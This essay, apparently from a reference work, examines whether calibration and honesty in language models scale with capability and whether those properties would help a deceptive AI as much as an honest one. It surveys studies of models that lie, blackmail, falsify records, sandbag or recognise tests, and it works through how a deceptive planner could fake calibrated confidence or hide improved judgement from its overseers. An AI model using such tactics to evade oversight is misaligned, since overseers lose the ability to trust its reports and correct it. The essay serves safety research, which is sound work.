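Researchers use the GPQA benchmark to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. They want to know whether a less knowledgeable judge can work out which of the AI's answers to trust. The AI's own GPQA score does not measure this, so its correlation with capability, even if accurate, is little evidence of whether oversight will improve with scale. Ren and colleagues replied to arguments like this that the existing tests fail to isolate any separate safety property, and that much of the research had drifted towards getting better answers.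 That is a fair complaint about the tests, but it does not show that greater capability will solve the oversight problem.

A better benchmark can sometimes separate a property from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed MASK to distinguish honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. The model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

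However, MASK's scoring rule may exaggerate the second figure. It does not count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief on the matter, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. Part of the apparent decline in honesty could therefore come from more capable models having more opportunities to lie.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A low correlation with capability cannot show that a benchmark measures anything important, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. Safety scores assigned by rolling dice would also have almost no correlation with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a reanalysis of their data on nine benchmarks that had passed the test. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these barely correlated with one another. So removing capability leaves a collection of different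 behaviours rather than a single quality called "safety", and someone still has to argue that each behaviour is important.

The measure with the lowest correlation can be a worse measure of safety. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records the model labels correctly, had a correlation of only 0.16. A model that labels every record safe gets a perfect specificity score, even though specificity looks like the purer measure of safety by the 40% convention.

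Small groups of models can also produce misleading correlations. Specificity had correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between specificity and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

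### Properties needed before scale supplies them

A rank correlation also doesn't show how well the models perform. Suppose five models, from weakest to strongest, resist misconceptions on 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 44% of questions. The correlation with capability is 100%, but at this rate no model will be reliable for a very long time. The correlation also cannot replace the slope β in the formula for D, because β measures how much safety rises with capability, while the correlation measures only how consistently it rises. Ren and colleagues also looked at slopes, but the rule of thumb that people take from their work concerns the correlation.

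A property that rises steeply with general capability can still arrive too late. Doctors who already rely on a model need it to admit uncertainty now, even if its successor in two years will do so without special training. Timing matters even more for oversight, because developers who use an AI to check another AI's work need the checker to be reliable before they depend on it. If checkers become reliable only in a much more capable generation, developers must build that generation without a reliable checker.

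The same growth in scale also brings dangers. In the 2024 figures, the more capable models that did best on TruthfulQA also did best on questions about biological weapons. This is a reason to want some protective properties earlier than they would come with scale, much as Bostrom wanted vaccines before biological weapons. Work on a property that is highly correlated with capability deserves credit only for making it arrive sooner, as with confidence training that would have become standard a year later. The value of that extra time depends on what could go wrong in the meantime.

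### Correlation and cause

The argument from scale also holds only if capability, or the computing power behind it, produces the property. More capable models differ from weaker ones in other ways, including their developer, their release date and how they were trained to act as assistants. The base models provide a partial check because they have not had that training. Among them, the correlation with capability was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for resistance to sycophancy, so assistant training alone cannot explain the 2024 pattern.

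Yet developers make a large difference. In the blackmail and leak scenarios of Wang and colleagues, Mistral Large misbehaved in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Models with similar exam scores but different developers differed in safety. This is weak evidence because there were only a few models per developer, but it suggests that training choices matter at least as much as capability.

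Following one model through its training removes some of these differences, because its size stays the same. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models. On the test of opinions, the base models sided with the user about 72% of the time. After training on examples of good answers to instructions, the figure rose to between 80% and 92%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 model versions from five families. Base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with assistant training dropped answers under such objections.

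The two studies have conflicting results on such objections. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than the same models did after instruction training. Base models are hard to test in conversation, and the team had to discard replies in which the models made up their own questions, so the method may explain the conflict. In both studies, though, sycophancy changed considerably while model size did not.

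For a developer who wants to improve a reasoning property, causation matters more than correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Likewise, a high correlation between avoiding misconceptions and general capability does not prove that training a model to avoid misconceptions would make it better at everything else. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that training will leave capability unchanged. For example, calibration could be unrelated to capability among today's models, and a new method of teaching it might still improve a model's judgement generally.

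## Testing by training: what else changes when the property improves?

Existing models differ in too many ways for a researcher to isolate the effect of one reasoning property, but she can use training to change that property herself. She takes two copies of one model, trains one to be better calibrated, and tests whether it has also become better than the other at deceiving people. The copies started out identical, so any real difference between them comes from the extra training.

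The difference may not come from calibration, though. If the training used thousands of hard science questions, the first copy may deceive better because it practised difficult reasoning. A single experiment shows only the effect of one training method. If several different methods improve calibration and all have the same side effect, calibration is the likely cause.

### An experiment that also measures deception

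WX Blog wants to answer this question for each reasoning quality that people favour. Its example is whether a model with more consistent probabilities also becomes more willing or more able to deceive. The eventual aim is a benchmark on which developers can raise their scores only through qualities that favour safe superintelligence over unsafe. The post offers no detailed design and no results. An experiment that answers its question would need five parts:

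1. Train copies of one model to improve a single property, using several methods, such as imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning.
2. Vary the dose. Every copy gets the same number of training examples, but the share that teaches the property runs from none to all, and neutral examples make up the rest.
3. Use the copy with no such examples as the control, and repeat every run with a different random seed.
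4. Measure four things separately: the property, general capability, the ability to deceive when told to, and the propensity to deceive without being told to.
5. Train a further copy on ordinary material until its general capability matches that of the property-trained copy, and compare the two.

The control needs its own training because any further training can change a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. The model refused 87% of harmful requests before this training and 79% afterwards. The drop was within the noise of his short test, but he notes that earlier research also found that harmless training can weaken refusals.

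Ability and propensity need separate tests because a model can have one without much of the other. In a game from *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), GPT-4o and two other models schemed against another model in 0% to 50% of trials under some conditions. When they schemed, they succeeded at least 95% of the time. Counting only the attempts would have greatly underestimated their ability to deceive.

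### Which results would count for and against

Suppose the experiment produced these invented scores:

| What the copy trained on | Property | General capability | Deceives successfully when told to | Deceives without being told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data | 60 | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| Ordinary material, up to equal capability | 62 | 55 | 36% | 10% |
| The property | 80 | 55 | 36% | 6% |

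Training on the property raised the ability to deceive by 6 points over the neutral control. Ordinary training raised it by as much, so the increase is no more than we would expect from a capability gain of 5 points. The property itself is 18 points higher than in the equally capable copy, and the model deceives less often. This pattern would support a differential benefit, provided the property protects people, for example by helping users catch more errors.

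If the property-trained copy instead deceived successfully 50% of the time, that would be 14 percentage points more than its capability explains, and strong evidence against the claim that the property makes AI safer. That claim would also fail if ordinary training raised the property to 80, because the special training would then add nothing beyond what comes with greater capability.

The hardest result to judge would be a lower propensity combined with greater ability. Such a model is safer only while its propensity stays low, and later training might raise it again.

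If the ability to deceive rises with the dose under every training method, the property is probably responsible. If it rises under only one method, developers can switch to another.

A finding of "no increase in deception" means little unless the researchers also state how large an increase they could have missed. Kaplan calculated this limit for his tests of self-interest, which asked whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task did not require. With 30 questions in six wordings each, he could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the good answer. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

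### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have carried out the whole design, though a developer may have done so privately. The closest is *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), in which Yan, Xu and colleagues trained eight open models on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning and measured mathematical accuracy separately from compliance with harmful requests. The control training used the same questions but only required the model to copy earlier text. Compliance with harmful requests rose by about 5 percentage points after the reasoning training and hardly changed after the control training.

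The researchers then tested whether the kind of reasoning matters. Another model rewrote a set of long solutions in two versions, one with lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of the first answer instead of checking it, and one without them. After training on the lazy version, all eight models complied with harmful requests more often. After training on the careful version, five of the eight complied less often than before any training.

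The solutions were of similar length and differed mainly in quality, so this result is encouraging for people who hope that better reasoning can make a model safer. But the careful version did not protect every model. Compliance in Mixtral-8x7B still rose by 29 points, compared with 36 for the lazy version. The study also provides little evidence about deception, because a model can comply with a harmful request openly. It also did not compare the trained models with others of equal capability, so it does not answer WX Blog's question.

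Other experiments vary how much a model reasons before it answers, without training it. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work. The models recommended honesty more often if they first reasoned about the choice, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. But Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 23% of harmful requests with its reasoning mode on and 15% with it off. Both studies tested Qwen 3 models, so the same change may make a model both more honest and more willing to help with harm, which a single safety score would hide.

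### How far narrow training spreads

Training often changes much more than its target, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The training rewarded correct answers in the required format. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. The model's scores also rose by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC, two American mathematics competitions that were not part of the training.

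These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would also count as a 125% gain. The study apparently had no control model trained for equally long on neutral data, so some of the gain could come from practice in writing long answers in the right format. The average answer grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) during training. Still, the whole improvement is hard to explain without some general skill that both puzzles and competition problems require.

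The training method also mattered. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on a selection of its own correct solutions instead, it improved only slightly on new puzzles and relied more on memorising old ones. Researchers who used only this method might wrongly conclude that a reasoning skill does not spread.

*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) found more uneven effects. Training on a whole set of puzzle games raised mathematics scores by 8.22% on average, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. Scores on the easiest and hardest problems stayed the same or fell slightly. Among the individual games, puzzles in which letters stand for digits mainly improved algebra and number theory, while grid-filling puzzles improved geometry.

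Narrow training can also change what a model tends to do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the training presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the content and apparent purpose of the examples, not just the amount of training.

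The original headline figure of about 20% overstated how often the model gave misaligned answers. It came from eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 240 prompts, comparing each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others did so in only one run, which is a good reason to repeat every run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a loss of alignment in all four models it tested, but these were two GPT models and two very large Qwen models, so its results are compatible with Schreiber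 and Goldstein's.

GPT-4o again became misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, and its deception score worsened most, by 23 percentage points. A researcher who trains a model on one reasoning property should therefore not assume that its tendency to deceive stays the same, although neutral or careful examples are much less likely to corrupt a model than insecure code.

Side effects can also appear later than the intended skill. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment became detectable. Stopping training at that point avoided the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with varying the learning schedule, finding no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned. These results are compatible because stopping early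 usually means accepting a slightly worse fit. For a reasoning property, it would make sense to test the model throughout training to see whether deception begins to rise only after most of the benefit has appeared.

### Can a technique stay with one skill?

A broader objection to improving reasoning for safety is that any technique for training one reasoning skill can be repurposed for others. If a team trained models to be better at philosophy, the models would probably also get better at other questions without clear answers, including some that arise in building more powerful AI. Even if the gain stayed within philosophy, another developer could use the same technique to train a different skill.

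One precedent is asking a model to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. It worked for many kinds of problems and inspired the training methods behind modern reasoning models. Christiano's work on RLHF is another precedent.

The objection would be much weaker if someone found a technique that improved a narrow skill in a language model and had no wider use. The puzzle games are only a partial counterexample. Each helped some areas of mathematics more than others, but the training method, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, works for almost any skill whose answers a computer can check.

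The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a gain in one skill spreads to others within the same model, which the training experiment can measure. The second is that other developers will reuse the technique, which depends on what the technique requires. A technique that checks answers against known solutions is of little direct use in philosophy, where no such solutions exist. One that works without known solutions would be more useful for philosophy and probably also easier to apply elsewhere. So publishing the method could advance capabilities even if the experiment found no side effects in the trained model.

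### When tests miss deception

Every version of the experiment depends on tests of deception, and these may fail if a model recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89% at telling the two apart, on the same measure as for anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

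Whether recognition grows with model size is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that it does, based on 15 models, but it excluded the Qwen models because their pattern was anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined 11 models, including Qwen models, and found no such regularity. In two of its three model families, the internal signal was sometimes weaker in larger models.

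A model that can recognise a test need not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, by asking models directly, and had to assume that they answered honestly. Other experiments show that recognition can affect behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal signs of test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

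The bias can also run the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform, which would make its score on a test of its ability to deceive too low.

Comparing two copies removes some of this error. Kaplan argues that an AI judge's blind spots mostly cancel out if they are the same when it rates a model before and after training. The same would apply to test recognition, but only if the training does not change it. Suppose the control deceives in 20% of test scenarios and the property-trained copy in 10%. If the second copy has learned to recognise half of the scenarios as tests and is always honest in those, it still deceives in 20% of the others, as often as the control. So researchers also need to measure test recognition in every copy.

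Training meant only to improve capability can make a model reason more about being tested without making it behave better. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined successive versions of its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning that involved no safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In at least one scenario, the model reasoned more about oversight without writing longer answers, so length does not explain the increase there. Over the same training, misbehaviour stayed at a similarly high rate or increased in many scenarios.

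A test can miss some side effects even when the model isn't trying to hide them. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. With reasoning on, the model showed no detectable change in self-interest until the harmful share exceeded 75%. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave the good answer 30 points less often at a 75% share and 43 points less often at 100%. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the good answers did not conceal bad intentions in the reasoning. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the change. Researchers who train a reasoning property therefore need to test each copy with reasoning on and off.

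*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar gap. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, the researchers retrained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions in the standard test. When coding-related instructions preceded those questions, it again gave misaligned answers to two of them.

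These problems also affect the benchmark WX Blog hopes to create. Models trained to score well on it may learn to avoid deception, or they may learn to avoid being caught by the test. OpenAI faced this ambiguity in a scenario that tempts a model to falsify safety records. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the share of cases with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing about the test.

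## Would a deceptive AI gain as much?

A model that recognises a test can spoil a training experiment, but we can answer part of the question without an experiment, by working out on paper how much an agent with given goals gains from better judgement. The dual-use worry is that a property which improves an honest model's decisions improves a deceptive planner's just as much, so the property alone cannot favour the honest model.

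The worry rests on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at planning. Even if full rationality did lead to good values, an AI could have the planning skill without being fully rational. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that training is likely to produce a deceptive planner.

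### What calibration is worth to any agent

Suppose an agent can attempt something that brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, while doing nothing brings 0. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

The expected value of an attempt, pG − (1 − p)L, is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), so the agent should act only above that threshold. With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. An agent that believes its chance is 0.8 when it is really 0.6 will act. It expects to gain 0.2, but the attempt is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A calibrated agent believes its chance is 0.6, doesn't act and gets 0, so calibration leaves it 0.6 better off on average.

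The calculation is the same whatever the agent wants, so a deceptive planner and a medical model each save 0.6, measured in whatever they value. The medical model might be deciding whether to recommend a drug without asking for another test, where success means a recovery and failure means a dangerous interaction. The deceptive planner might be deciding whether to act against its overseers, where failure means they catch it and shut it down.

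Calibration does not always make an agent more cautious. If a deceptive planner puts its chance of success at 0.7 when it is really 0.9, it passes up an attempt with an expected value of 0.6, and better calibration would lead it to act. If its estimate falls from 0.95 to a correct 0.85, its decision doesn't change, because both are above the threshold for acting.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *U-Calibration* about what a forecaster should aim for without knowing what users of the forecasts want. To measure calibration error, they group the forecasts by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the number of events predicted and the number that happened, and add up the gaps. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance on 100 occasions and the event happens on 60 of them, the error is 80 − 60 = 20.

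They compared a user of the forecasts with someone who knows only the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. If each decision's payoff is between −1 and 1, the user's total shortfall against the other person is at most four times the calibration error. The deceptive planner's gains and losses fit this range once they are divided by 3. If it trusts all 100 forecasts of 80%, it acts every time and loses 20 in total on this scale. Someone who knows the base rate of 60% never acts and loses nothing, so the shortfall is 20, within the limit of 80. With no calibration error the limit is zero, so trusting the forecasts never does worse than using the base rate, whatever the user's goals.

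This guarantee is limited because a model that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good opportunity from a bad one. To benefit from calibration, a deceptive planner also needs information about which of its opportunities are real.

More accurate forecasts can leave an agent worse off if they are still overconfident. Kleinberg and colleagues gave an example in which an event happens half the time and a forecaster always claims certainty but is right only 80% of the time. This forecaster has a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, than one who always says 50% (0.20 versus 0.25, where lower is better). An agent then chooses between two bets. Betting on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. An agent that trusts the confident forecaster makes 0.3 per round on average, while one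 that assumes 50% always bets on the event and makes 0.4. Overconfidence can therefore be a safeguard against a deceptive planner, even one with better information than before.

The same saving per decision may not have the same practical value for both models. Bostrom observed that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. The medical model can ask the doctor, and she can correct its mistakes. A deceptive planner can hardly ask its overseers whether they would catch it, and it may not get a second chance. Accurate private judgement could therefore be worth more to the deceptive planner than to the medical model. But the medical model may face thousands of close decisions a day, while the deceptive planner may rarely find an opportunity near its threshold. The calculation does not show which of them gains more overall, but it gives no reason to expect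 that private accuracy favours good goals.

### A break-even rule

A developer usually has to decide on the training without knowing whether the model is aligned. A simple rule, which is this reference's own, shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the property lowers the risk of a disaster by B if the AI is aligned and raises it by H if it is not. If q is the probability that the AI is misaligned, the property lowers the risk on average by

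(1 − q)B − qH

This is positive only while q is below B/(B + H). If B is 4 per thousand and H is 12 per thousand, the property helps only while the probability of misalignment is below 25%. At a probability of 10%, it lowers the risk by 2.4 per thousand, and at 40% it raises the risk by the same amount. Like the agent with G = 1 and L = 3, the developer stands to lose three times what she could gain, so she needs to be at least 75% sure that the model is aligned.

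H depends heavily on how the model is deployed. A deceptive model that can only answer a doctor's questions has few opportunities to use better judgement against its overseers, while one that runs experiments unsupervised in a data centre has many. The same training could be worthwhile for the first model and too dangerous for the second. The rule treats every misaligned model alike, although some are merely sycophantic or careless and have no hidden plan that better calibration would serve. It also assumes the training leaves q unchanged, which a developer would have to test.

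Nobody knows the value of q for a future system, and part of the disagreement is philosophical. Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as survival, resources and better reasoning. If it holds in a strong form, many kinds of misaligned AI would have a reason to work against their overseers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might be of limited use for prediction, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thought the idea was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that none of the leading defences,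 including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, supports a claim strong enough to justify the usual fears.

These doubts are reasons to lower the estimate of q. They do not change how useful calibration is to an AI that does have a hidden goal, however it acquired that goal.

A developer who cannot lower q can still look for reasons to expect a larger B or a smaller H. Overseers may learn what the model knows or respond to the improvement, or deception may depend mostly on other abilities. Each reason must still hold if the AI fakes the property.

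### Private and disclosed accuracy

A reasoning property that stays private improves only the model's own decisions. Disclosing it also gives other people something to act on, as the model's stated doubt did for the doctor in the opening example, so disclosure adds to B. A deceptive planner gets the private benefit whether or not it discloses anything.

A deceptive AI may also have good reason to disclose nothing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses an informed party who chooses how much to reveal before someone else acts. In one example, the informed party gets about 0.71 by revealing nothing, without having to lie, and 0 by revealing everything, because the truth would lead the other person to choose an outcome the informed party dislikes.

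Language models can already withhold information they have. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes a conversation in which a reasoning model acknowledged its limitations in its written reasoning, then hid them from the user and made up plausible excuses. The example comes from a role-playing test, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

A deceptive AI could fake the disclosed property. Suppose developers check a model's stated confidence on 1,000 questions, of which 990 are exam questions and ten ask whether code that the model wrote is safe. A deceptive model could answer the exam questions with perfect calibration, then state 95% confidence that each piece of code is safe while privately putting the chance at 50%. If five of the ten turn out to be unsafe, the model has overstated the number of safe pieces by 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Averaged over 1,000 answers,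 this adds at most 0.45 percentage points to the calibration error, which hardly anyone would notice. The good result on exam questions would then make the overseers more willing to trust the model about its code.

A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of honesty on the questions that matter most. Disclosure helps more when overseers can eventually check the answers to those questions, or when the model cannot predict which answers they will check. A deceptive model would then have to report its confidence accurately almost everywhere to avoid being caught, and overseers would get most of the benefit of an honest model for as long as the checks continued. When nobody can check the answer even afterwards, as in much of philosophy and strategy, a deceptive model is unlikely to be caught.

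### When better judgement works against the agent

In the standard models of decision-making, free information never makes an agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom pointed out that these models assume that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. If they can, they may react. For example, people will soon refuse to play cards with someone they know has seen their hands.

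*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that when one player gets better information, all the players may change their behaviour, and the better-informed player can end up preferring to know less. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) says it is well known that even private information can have negative value in such situations.

If overseers learn that training has made a model much better at telling real opportunities from traps, they can give it fewer permissions, rely less on traps and have people check more of its work. A deceptive planner might then have fewer chances to do harm than it had with its old, overconfident judgement. In that case H would be small or even negative.

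But this protection requires overseers to know about the improvement and act on it. A deceptive planner could keep giving overconfident answers after its private judgement had improved, so that nobody saw a reason to restrict it. Deliberate training has some advantage over an improvement that comes unnoticed with scale, because the developers know what they were trying to teach and can take precautions without waiting for the model to show the skill. In practice, though, a company may respond to a better calibration score by giving the model more freedom, which would raise H.

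A property can also limit how a model can use its knowledge. If a model has to keep its answers consistent, a lie on one subject may contradict its answers on others. If it has to do its reasoning where overseers can read it, a plan may be harder to hide, though a plausible but false explanation might still satisfy them.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning itself makes deception harder to sustain. Yuan and colleagues, who found that models responded more honestly to dilemmas after reasoning, also tested how stable the answers were. They reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers and added random noise to the models' internal activity. All three changes reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. When they interrupted the reasoning after each sentence to ask for an answer, models stayed with the honest answer for longer stretches than with the deceptive one. They suggest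 that reasoning moves a model among possible answers until it settles on a stable one, which is usually honest.

This effect did not make the remaining deception easy to spot. Another model that read the reasoning predicted the recommendation correctly about 97% of the time when it was honest, but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive, barely better than guessing. The tested models favoured honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning. For a deceptive planner, the stable answer might instead be the deceptive one, and more reasoning could then lead it back to deception. The experiments are encouraging for ordinary models, but they give little reassurance about an AI that only imitates one.

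### Whether deception depends on other skills

Besides estimating its chances well, a deceptive planner has to work out what its overseers believe, get them to believe something false and keep up the deception afterwards. If it is bad at any of those other tasks, better calibration may add little to H. Some supporters of training conceptual reasoning argue on similar grounds that only part of the gain would carry over to scheming.

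Models have become better at deceiving. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3 failed at deception even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 could do it. In a 2023 study of Hoodwinked, a game in which one player is secretly a killer, GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. Nobody has established whether the improvement came from size, more training data or training methods such as RLHF.

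It is less clear whether deception is a separate skill. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on a collection of social games. Of the 45 pairs of models, 43 ranked in the same order on the deception games as on all the games together. This is weaker evidence against a separate skill than it looks, because the deception games also count towards the overall rating.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for winning games with hidden roles did not reliably make them better at such games overall. Gains were strongest in games that gave more structured feedback during play. The paper distinguishes social reading (inferring what others are hiding) from social influence (changing what they believe and do). Calibration should help mainly with social reading, so a deceptive planner could know exactly how suspicious its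 overseers are and still be unable to reassure them.

Overseers also need to read others well, and some AI overseers may be poor at it. In *SocialGrid* (2026), six open models with between 14 and 120 billion parameters played a game in which crew members try to identify impostors among them. They were right 29.9% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing, and the larger models did no better. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, so it does not show that AI overseers in general are this weak. But if calibration helps both deceivers and overseers, and the overseers lack the skill to find deceivers, the deceivers may gain more.

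A model may deliberately underperform in tests, so a poor result in persuasion or social reading could also lead developers to set H too low. That mistake would be most harmful with a model that plans well enough to fake the result.

### Do better reasoners deceive more often?

Greater skill at deception raises H but is not evidence of a higher q. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that in experiments where newer models outperformed older ones at deception, the researchers usually supplied the goal in the prompt.

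More capable models sometimes deceive less because they can do the task honestly. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on increasingly difficult questions without asking or tempting them to deceive. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini began to show deceptive behaviour at a difficulty setting of 5, while stronger ones such as o4-mini did so only at 20. The stronger model may have looked more honest on easy questions only because it was further from the limit of its ability.

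Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, compared nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair consisted of a neutral task and the same task with an added temptation, such as a reward for success, a threat of replacement, weak checking or a conflicting instruction. The models had access to the relevant facts, for instance that a file did not exist. If a model nevertheless reported that it had downloaded the file, the researchers could count this as deception instead of ignorance. These are some of the deception rates with a temptation present:

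| Model | Reporting on the use of tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.2% | 68.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27.1% | 10.7% | 94.0% |

The link between capability and deception depended on the task. More capable models generally deceived less when reporting on tools and slightly more when coding. In long tasks, most models deceived so often that capability made little visible difference. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar capability scores for long tasks, yet one deceived about twice as often as the other. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, decided what counted as deception. It agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases, but it comes from the same company as three of the models and may share some of their blind spots.

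Good behaviour in neutral conditions was a poor predictor of behaviour under temptation. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral long tasks and in nearly all of the tempting ones. Stronger temptation did not always produce more deception. When Xu and colleagues gradually combined four kinds of temptation in one task, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and it openly refused more often. They think the combination made the manipulation obvious. A developer who tests only with blatant temptations could conclude that a model is much more honest than it is.

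Results from different tests can also conflict. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows that a room is deadly and can warn the other agents or let them walk into it. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived them in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. Rates among GPT models ranged from 6% to 90%, so the company that made a model was a poor predictor of how often it deceived. In *DecepEval*, however, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 84.7% of the long tasks that included a temptation.

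A developer cannot infer q, the probability of misalignment, from a capability score, because models of similar capability differ so much in how readily they deceive. A single deception test is not enough either, because a model that deceives under temptation may not be pursuing a hidden plan. Since similarly capable models vary this much, training that makes a model less inclined to deceive could matter more to the decision than further work on calibration. With B = 4 and H = 12, calibration training raises the risk by 0.8 per thousand if the probability of misalignment is 30%. If other training first halved this to 15%, the same calibration training would lower the risk by 1.6 per thousand.

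## The effect on timing, and the case of conceptual reasoning

The break-even rule applies to an improvement in one model at one moment, but the same improvement can also change the order in which AI systems acquire abilities. If AIs become good at safety research before they can overpower the people in charge of them, those people have time to use the research; otherwise it comes too late.

### The timing test

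In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Stastny turned this into a test. They want improvements that bring forward the date when AIs can fully automate safety work, relative to the dates when AIs gain more dangerous abilities.

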